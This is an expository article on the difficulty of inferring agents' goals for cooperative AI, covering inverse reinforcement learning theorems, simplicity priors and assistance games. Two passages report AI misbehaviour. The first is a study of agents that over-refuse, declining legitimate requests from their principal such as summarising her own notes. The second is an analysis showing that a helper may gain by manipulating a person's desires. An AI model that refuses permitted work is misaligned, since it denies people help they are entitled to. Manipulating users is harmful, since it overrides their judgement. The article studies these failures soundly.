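# Why it is hard to infer what other agents want, and what this means for cooperative AI

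## What it means to infer another agent's goals, and why cooperation can depend on it

Inferring another agent's goals means working out what it is trying to bring about from its actions, its words and its situation. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Psychologists treat this ability as part of mind-reading, or theory of mind, which means attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone else. Since about 2000, computer scientists have worked on algorithms that infer a goal from recorded behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

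Inferring other agents' goals is central to cooperative AI, a field that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out to define. The field studies how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper lists understanding other agents first among the capabilities this requires, followed by communication, commitment and institutions. An agent that misunderstands its partner can prevent an outcome they both want, even if neither means any harm.

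### Goals, preferences and the numbers that stand for them

Ruth comes into a shared kitchen in the morning to make herself a hot drink. Her flatmate Owen is already there and wants to help.

An agent's *goal* is the outcome it acts to bring about, such as a cup of tea. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect what a person does, and from habits, which may continue after they have stopped making sense. Experimenters tell a goal from a habit by changing the environment. If they move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops running to the old spot, they infer that the rat's goal was the water.

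A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. For example, Ruth ranks tea above coffee and coffee above plain water. A *utility function* gives better outcomes higher numbers, but a ranking alone doesn't determine how far apart those numbers should be. The standard way to measure the distances is with gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits to Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We can offer Ruth a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery between tea and water, adjusting the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives tea with probability 3/4, coffee is three quarters of the way from water to tea, so water can have utility 0, coffee 0.75 and tea 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work just as well, because stretching or shifting the whole scale changes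 none of her choices. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, a 0.75 for Ruth can't be compared with a 0.75 for Owen.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical feedback, the utility function takes the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action. These numbers are added up over time. Ruth's reward function might assign −1 to every minute of waiting and +10 to the first sip.

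Owen can see none of this, only parts of Ruth's *policy*, the rule for what she does in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word *planner* for whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including mistakes and biases. If Ruth wants tea but is half asleep, she may grab the coffee tin because it is nearer. Owen then sees her make coffee, and unless he knows something about her planner, he will wrongly conclude that she prefers coffee.

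On one view, he has made no mistake. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop the mental states altogether, so Ruth prefers coffee because she took it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed Samuelson. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and the problem of inference exists only on that definition.

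Even then, a reward function may be the wrong way to represent a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising summed reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions under which this is true: the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, plus a fifth about how preferences behave over time.

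Some ordinary preferences cannot be expressed in the usual form, as a reward function over current states. Suppose Ruth wants the same drink on Saturday and Sunday and does not mind which. Let tea have rewards t₁ and t₂ on the two days, and coffee c₁ and c₂. The weekends she likes are worth t₁ + t₂ and c₁ + c₂, and the ones she dislikes are worth t₁ + c₂ and c₁ + t₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the two good weekends cannot both beat the two bad ones. A reward function can express her preference if Sunday's state includes a record of Saturday's drink. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function over current states can express. An observer who considers only such functions may therefore be unable to find the agent's real goal.

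### A game in which ignorance alone does the damage

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the need for understanding with a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Each cell below lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

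Column does better working on problem C, whatever Row does. Row mainly wants to work on the same problem as Column and is equally happy with either one. Both get their best result by working on C together.

Now suppose Row does not know Column's taste and gives probability *p* to Column choosing C. Row's expected payoffs are:

- from C: 1 × *p* − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 1.1*p* − 0.1
- from D: 0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

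C is the better choice only when 2.1*p* > 1.1, which means *p* must be above about 0.52. If Row puts *p* at 0.5, Row expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so Row picks D. Column works on C, as she would have anyway. Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1. Row chose correctly given what Row believed, and neither player was greedy or dishonest.

With the same payoffs and even odds, Row expects 0.5 from guessing. If Row could learn Column's choice in advance, Row would match it and get 1. Knowing the choice is therefore worth up to 0.5 to Row, and Row should guess if finding out would reduce the payoff by more than that.

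To predict what Column will do, Row needs some belief about her planner as well as her preferences, although a weak belief is enough here. If Column acted on her preference only half the time, Row should still choose D.

This game does not represent all cooperation, because players can understand each other's goals and still fail to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, which Dafoe and colleagues present alongside it, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 0. Both can know all of this and still hunt hare, because each has to be more than about 55% sure that the other will hunt stag. Better understanding can even prevent cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, players who reason far enough about each other's knowledge of the final round will defect from the first.

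Row would not need to know Column's preferences if it could forecast Column's behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues accept that knowing another agent's strategy is sufficient, but think it implausible to learn a strategy from behaviour alone. Most games have far too many possible strategies to search, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and agents may have reasons to hide theirs.

Goals also carry over to new situations in a way that behaviour does not. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that on one occasion wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and on another the big cheese and a small pink one. Its best path bends one way in the first case and the other way in the second. A rat that follows the average of the two paths may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas a rat that combines the two goals before planning its path collects all three.

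### Inverse planning

The standard account of how an observer gets from actions to goals is *inverse planning*, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned into a computational model. Planning runs from a goal to actions. The observer runs it backwards and asks which goals would make the observed actions sensible. Bayes' rule does the bookkeeping:

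P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely each goal was before anyone acted. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal.

Suppose Owen assigns a prior probability of 0.5 each to Ruth wanting tea and wanting coffee. Ruth puts the kettle on. He thinks she would do that with probability 0.9 if she wanted tea and 0.7 if she wanted coffee. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.45 and 0.35, so the posterior probability of tea is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56. He has learned only a little, since putting the kettle on is a sensible first step for either drink.

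How much an action reveals depends on what else the agent could have done. If the kitchen also had an espresso machine, so that a coffee drinker would reach for the kettle only 20% of the time, seeing someone switch on the kettle would put the probability that they want tea at 0.82. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people sharing a burrito at a food truck. An onlooker would normally take them for a couple or close friends, but would be much less confident if the truck was nearly out of food. In most laboratory tests the experimenter supplies the list of options, whereas in everyday life the observer has to come up with it.

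The likelihoods also contain an assumption about the planner, usually that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*. Such an agent chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the product of an option's value and a consistency parameter. When the parameter is zero, Ruth acts at random and Owen learns nothing from the kettle. When it is high, she rarely makes mistakes. This model handles random errors, but it handles systematic ones badly because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the inference goes wrong when an agent keeps repeating the same mistake. If Ruth takes the nearest tin every morning and it happens to hold coffee, Owen will infer that she strongly prefers coffee.

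Inferring a goal also depends on the observer's prior, meaning their expectations about what sorts of goals people have and how often people change them. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Her movements fit all three explanations, so the observer needs the prior to choose between them. This is why Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge.

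### What gets in the way

Preferences can be hard to infer even when agents' interests align. Dafoe and colleagues note that preferences may be computationally intractable, and that people probably cannot state their preferences about broad phenomena completely or satisfactorily. People may also lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences. When interests conflict, agents may gain by misreporting what they want. For example, a seller might ask 15,000 dollars for a car but be willing to accept 12,000.

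Watching an agent instead of asking what it wants is also difficult, because the same behaviour fits many goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Inference also takes time and computation, since the observer must in effect solve the other agent's planning problem for each candidate goal. If two agents' goals conflict, a helper has to decide whose goals matter more, without a common scale for comparing them.

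An agent may also have no definite preference to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Learning more or thinking harder resolves some gaps in preference like this one, but others could be resolved in more than one way, and some are never resolved. Some authors hold that people construct their preferences when asked about them, in which case asking the question affects the answer.

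### One principal or several parties

A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an agent acts. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and a machine that serves her a "vertical" coordination problem. It has one clear principal, and no conflict remains if the machine comes to want what she wants. "Horizontal" problems involve two or more principals whose preferences all count. Dafoe and colleagues consider these problems central to cooperative AI because they involve bargaining, trust and credible promises as well as inferring what others want.

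Deployed systems do not always fit neatly into one of these two categories. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values the company Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude, lists several principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Claude is meant to trust each to a different degree. The document defines helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than naive instruction-following. A model that is helpful in this sense has to infer goals even when it has explicit orders.

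Some agents serve one principal while talking to somebody else. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) describe an AI agent selling a used car for an owner who has told it her lowest price. The buyer tries to infer that price by asking what she would accept, and the agent has to keep it from him. Li and Shi tested 13 language models, including GPT-5, in conversations of this type. Nine of the models failed their principal in fewer than a fifth of the cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing things the principal was entitled to ask for, such as a summary of her own notes, rather than by giving secrets away. An agent can therefore know what its principal wants and still serve her badly because it treats every request as an attack.

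*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) states that the overlap of principals' preferences "rapidly diminishes" as their number grows, and that it is effectively empty for humanity as a whole. For example, if ten people would each accept half of 1,000 options, independently of one another, on average only about one option would suit them all. Combining preferences is easy when no two people rank any pair of options in opposite ways, because the group can choose whatever someone prefers and nobody opposes. When people do disagree, no simple rule for combining their preferences is plausible in every case, even with perfect knowledge of what each person wants.

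Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems on what an observer can infer about an agent's goals, how much computation this takes, and how one might weigh one agent's goals against another's. Experiments on people and AI systems, surveys, and records from deployed products show how much these limits matter in practice.

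## Theorems on what behaviour reveals about goals

Suppose Owen has watched Ruth for so long that he can predict what she will do in any situation that could arise in her kitchen. He knows her whole policy, so watching her longer would teach him nothing more. Most of the theorems below assume the observer knows this much, and he still can't work out her reward function. It is not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would determine it uniquely. How much ambiguity remains depends on what Owen may assume about her planner. If he knows that she never makes mistakes, the ambiguity is often harmless, but if he may assume nothing, every reward function remains possible.

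### An agent that makes no mistakes

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let R list the reward of each state, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let P_π and P_a be tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the first under the observed policy and the second under some action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

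(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The bracket in front compares where the policy leads next with where action a would lead. The condition therefore requires that no change of action would increase the agent's expected total discounted reward. Many reward functions satisfy it, including the one that is zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good.

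Some of this ambiguity exists only because utility scales have no fixed zero or unit. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the agent's optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a with

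R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Ruth gets a reward of 10 from her tea and none from any other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The state "water boiled" has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| She boils the water | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| She makes the tea | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
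| She pours the boiled water away | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |

Boiling the water and making tea is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped ones. Boiling the water and pouring it away is worth 0 under both. Owen therefore can't tell a Ruth who cares only about tea from a Ruth who enjoys a boiling kettle, hates to waste hot water and likes tea half as much. In general, each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, which is the same for every plan.

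Adding a constant c to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), in every state. This equivalence holds only if the agent can't end the episode. If Ruth could end it by leaving the kitchen, a bonus for every minute spent there would give her a reason to stay longer. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, rescaling is the only other change to the rewards that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

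An observer who sees only one environment faces more ambiguity than this. Watching a flawless agent there shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much, so the agent might find the second-best drink revolting or nearly as good as tea.

Amin and Singh call this further ambiguity *experimental*, because new experiments can remove it, and the ambiguity about constants and units *representational*, because no experiment can. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to square x of a grid from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Rearranging the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one new layout, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which also shows something about the relative size of the two rewards.

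An experimenter who could build any environment would need only about 27 of them to measure how much an agent values each of 1,000 states, to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. First the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round eliminates half the remaining candidates for the best state, so finding it takes about 10 environments, and finding the worst state the same way takes about 10 more. Then the experimenter measures all the other states at once with the lottery that measured Ruth's liking for coffee, here a gamble between the best state and the worst. Each environment halves the range of possible odds, so this step takes about 7.

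Few experimenters have such powers. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and ten settings of the algorithm. Even the best attempt was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Their division holds for rewards attached to states. Potential shaping adds a term that depends on the move from one state to the next, so it can't apply to such rewards except as a constant. If the agent may care about the moves themselves, like a person who enjoys the walk more than the destination, no environment with the same discount factor can rule out potential shaping.

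Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what Owen wants the reward function for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this precise by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every function in a group leads to the same result. Most kinds of data are good enough for computing the best policy in the environment where the observer collected them. Error-free rankings of whole courses of action are an exception, because they don't show how much better one course is than another, and an agent that faces chance events needs this information to judge which risks to take.

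Using the reward function in a different environment is riskier. Suppose pressing the kettle's switch boils the water half the time and blows a fuse the other half. Owen may infer that pressing it is worth 5 to Ruth on average, but he can't tell whether boiling is worth 10 and the blown fuse 0, or the other way round. This makes no difference while the kettle stays faulty. Once someone repairs it, Ruth should press the switch if boiling is worth 10 and has no reason to if it is worth 0. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this: wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected values. Their result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, and this particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action.

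### Strong wishes and careful choosers

An agent that sometimes slips is in one respect easier to read than a flawless one. If Ruth always takes the better of two drinks, Owen learns her ranking. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she errs more often when the drinks are close in value, so her error rate contains information about how close they are. For two options, writing β for the consistency parameter,

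P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The logarithm of the odds that she picks the better option equals β × gap. Skalse and colleagues proved that such noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about goals than error-free ones. The result assumes this exact form of noise and unlimited data.

But β and the gap appear only as a product. Ruth picks tea 88% of the time if tea is worth 2 more than coffee to her and her consistency is 1, but also if tea is worth only 1 more and her consistency is 2. No record of her choices, however long, can show whether she has a strong preference or a milder one that she follows more consistently. Skalse and colleagues assume β is known, in which case a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the rewards up to potential shaping and the kind of reallocation in the faulty-kettle example. If β is unknown, the policy doesn't determine the scale of the rewards either.

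As long as β stays the same, choices reveal the relative strength of an agent's preferences. Suppose Ruth picks tea over coffee 88% of the time and coffee over water 73% of the time. The log odds are about 2 and 1, so her preference for tea over coffee is twice as strong as her preference for coffee over water, whatever the value of β. The inference fails if she chooses more carefully in some situations than in others. If she chooses tea 73% of the time before breakfast and 88% of the time at noon, she may want tea more at noon, or she may be choosing more carefully because she is more awake. The inference also fails between people, whose β may differ, which is a problem for anyone who has to weigh Ruth's wants against Owen's.

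### An observer who assumes nothing about the planner

Perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality are both assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what behaviour reveals about goals without these assumptions. They call a pair (p, R), consisting of a planner p and a reward function R, compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To help someone, an observer has to separate p from R, because it should serve R and compensate for the faults in p.

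Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that every reward function has a compatible planner, since a planner can ignore its input and always return the agent's policy π. Observing the agent in more environments, which resolves experimental ambiguity, does not help here because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the agent behaves in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

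They single out three compatible pairs as degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and makes tea by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, fumbles included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most |

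A fourth pair is more worrying because it is built from a sensible one. Suppose (p, R) describes Ruth correctly, so that she likes tea and pursues it with the usual human failings. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given the negative of that function. Then (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R), but it describes Ruth as someone who hates tea and makes it every morning because she tends to act against her own preferences.

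A helper would act differently under each of these readings. Under the first, it would see no reason to do anything. Under the second, it would hand Ruth the coffee tin she reaches for by mistake, because that reading rules out mistakes. Under the reversed reading, it would hide the tea.

How badly could such a helper do? Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. *Regret* is the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible one. For every policy π that the helper might follow,

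max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to Ruth and the wrong one −1. If Owen always makes tea, his regret may be 2. If he tosses a coin, his regret is 1 on average whichever drink she prefers, and the theorem shows that no strategy can guarantee less. Watching Ruth for years would not improve this guarantee without some assumption about her planner. One reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this result was essentially the same as Everitt's theorem, and judged the paper's argument about simplicity to be its main contribution.

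### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the endless theories that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same preference does not rule out the degenerate planner-reward pairs, even though these all sound contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

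A program for the simplest pair compatible with Ruth's behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce her policy π. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the first pair, those lines are "ignore the reward and return π". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair adds at most two changes of sign.

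The sensible pair may be long, because it has to specify where Ruth's behaviour departs from her interests and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an anchoring experiment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to include why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. They conclude that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

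This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. The sensible pair may need a long description, but if brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for π might still work by computing that pair first. The three degenerate pairs would then each have to contain that program plus a wrapper, so a preference for simplicity would slightly favour the sensible pair.

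How slight the difference is depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, and a preference for simplicity would then favour that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which their basic operations add at most a small constant c to a program's length. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, and the size of c matters because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. The same reviewer objected that c could be large and asked for an upper limit. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, the reviewer found their case for the complexity of the sensible pair convincing and raised the paper's score.

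These doubts apply least to the reversed pair, because "take the maximum" and "take the minimum" are equally short in any ordinary programming language, as are +1 and −1. A prior that favoured liking tea over loathing it would therefore have to be based on something other than length.

Other repairs also fail to rule out every degenerate pair. Penalising programs that run slowly does not eliminate the planner that ignores its reward, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but one can then build a new degenerate pair that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

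The same trick works in physics, where a "law" that simply lists every event in the history of the universe also fits the data. That rarely troubles physicists, who want a theory to predict what will happen, including what would happen if they intervened. Owen can already predict everything Ruth will do, but he needs the split itself, because two pairs with identical predictions can require opposite kinds of help.

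### The assumptions people use instead

People do separate goals from rationality when they interpret behaviour, quickly and with a fair amount of agreement. Someone who sees Ruth search three cupboards and leave without tea will say that she failed to find any, not that she enjoys opening cupboards. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. One such assumption, used in revealed-preference theory, is that people choose what is best for them. Boltzmann rationality is another. Owen also needs one if he asks Ruth what she wants, because her answer is itself behaviour, and he has to assume that she means what she says.

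People don't always agree on how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A helper built with one person's assumptions might therefore misjudge what someone else wants.

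Looking inside the agent could replace some of these assumptions. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a full house at poker, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are opposites in this hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. If Alice were a program, we could check her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that helps only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

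Manipulation makes the same problem worse. Suppose an advertiser talks Ruth into buying an espresso machine. Perhaps she now wants it, or perhaps her desires haven't changed and the advertiser has overridden her judgement. Everything she does is consistent with both readings. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper that assigns even a small probability to the first reading may do best, by its own estimate, by manipulating her into a desire that is very easy to satisfy.

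### A known goal in a new environment

Suppose now that the observer knows the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees an AI system's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them, and the payoffs it is trying to maximise. They assume the system always chooses what it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. They call such a system *grounded*. The observer still doesn't know the system's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

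In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the observer nor the AI can tell apart.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Result of treatment A | Result of treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | bad | good |
| 2 | poor | bad | good |
| 3 | poor | good | bad |
| 4 | good | good | good |
| 5 | poor | bad | bad |

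Treatment B works for three types of patient in five and treatment A for two, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

Types 1 and 4 already had good blood pressure, so nothing changes for them. B still works for both and A for one. Nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond once their blood pressure is good, so the AI could believe anything about them. If it believes that A would work for all three and B for none, it expects A to succeed for four types in five and B for two, so B's advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If it believes the opposite, it expects A to succeed for one type in five and B for all of them, so A's advantage is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. These are the two bounds that Bellot and colleagues report. The AI might expect either treatment to be worse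 than the other, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

The theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision, which depends largely on how common the new circumstances already were in the old environment. Suppose that a share *p* of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and that B worked for all of them and A for half. B's advantage is then at least *p* − (0.5*p* + 1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 1. In the example, *p* = 0.4, so this lower bound is −0.4. If *p* is above two thirds, the bound is positive, and the observer can be sure that the AI will not switch to A.

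Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone does not reveal whether an AI system considers its decisions fair or harmful, because those judgements depend on what it believes would have happened if it had decided otherwise.

### Acting well without a unique answer

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) handle this ambiguity by choosing the action whose worst loss is smallest over the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that fits what the observer knows. Most existing algorithms instead pick one member of this set more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were correct.

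Suppose Owen knows that Ruth likes tea at least as much as coffee, by some amount between 0 and 1, and that waiting for tea would make her worse off by 0.3. If he makes tea, the worst case is that she likes both equally, and the loss is 0.3. If he makes coffee, the worst case is that she prefers tea by 1, and the loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. He should therefore make tea, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.3. Lazzati and Metelli call this bound the *uninformativeness* of what the observer knows for the purpose at hand. If Ruth didn't mind waiting, it would be zero, because tea could never be the wrong choice. If it is too high, Owen has to find out more or accept a weaker guarantee.

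The method assumes that the feasible set contains the true reward function, which requires the observer to have the right model of how Ruth's goals lead to her behaviour. If every planner is possible, the feasible set contains every reward function, and the half-maximal bound applies again.

The other response is to collect better data. Earlier work proved that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs and studies which environments to use when each demonstration is expensive. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can cheaply change an object's weight or friction but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration.

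Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the rewards. Then it repeatedly picks the environment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty that matters for acting well in other environments. After *n* rounds, the error in transferring the learnt reward function to any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, regardless of the number of environments. For environments outside the set, some error may be permanent. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward function.

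The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the observer has to know in advance what the expert might care about. They also assume that the expert makes no systematic mistakes and that the expert's consistency parameter is known, though it cannot be inferred from choices alone. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert departs from the model, the guarantees weaken in proportion to how much reward the expert loses by doing so. The guarantees are therefore more useful for a skilled operator of a robot arm, who probably loses little reward this way, than for Ruth before breakfast, who may lose more.

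### Worst cases and typical ones

To prove that observation cannot settle a question, it is enough to find two explanations that fit the same data. Such a proof doesn't show how likely each explanation is to be true. In the medical example, suppose each of the three unseen patient types is equally likely to do well or badly on each treatment, and all six outcomes are independent. This gives 64 equally likely combinations. The AI would keep preferring B in 42 of them, be indifferent in 15 and switch to A in 7. Only one of the 64 produces the bound of −0.4.

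Given those odds, it is sensible to bet that the AI will stay with B. But the odds depend on an assumption about what the AI believes, and the theorem was about an observer who makes no such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is similar. Owen can safely ignore the possibility that someone hates tea and makes it every morning by mistake, because hardly anyone does. But his confidence rests on his assumptions about people, and he has much less to go on when the agent is an unfamiliar kind of machine. Experiments would be needed to show how often human observers get such judgements right, and Armstrong and Mindermann ran none.

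## Theorems on agents who know they are being interpreted

So far Ruth has behaved as if Owen weren't there. Once she knows that he is trying to work out what she wants, her actions also serve as messages. If she wants him to succeed, she can act in ways that make her goal easier to infer. If she would gain by misleading him, he has reason to doubt her even when she is honest.

### A person who wants to be understood

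*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the friendly case as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, given by the person's reward function. This function depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. Both know the prior probability of each value of θ, and each sees what the other does. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should aim for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, it gains by learning θ, and she gains by teaching it.

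Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person pursues her goal as if she were alone. A small example from the paper shows why she shouldn't. She values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

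Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that expects this would infer only that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
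| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone working alone would choose it only at 0.5. This proves that demonstrating a task expertly is not always the best way to teach it, even to a robot that expects expert demonstrations. The benefit can be small. Here, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69, averaged over all values of θ, because it changes her choice in 11% of cases.

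Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated expert headed for the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. A simulated teacher chose routes that showed the robot more about the reward function, and the robot then lost less reward when it acted alone. The robot did best when it assumed the teacher was moderately consistent, because it can learn less from choices it assumes are random or flawless.

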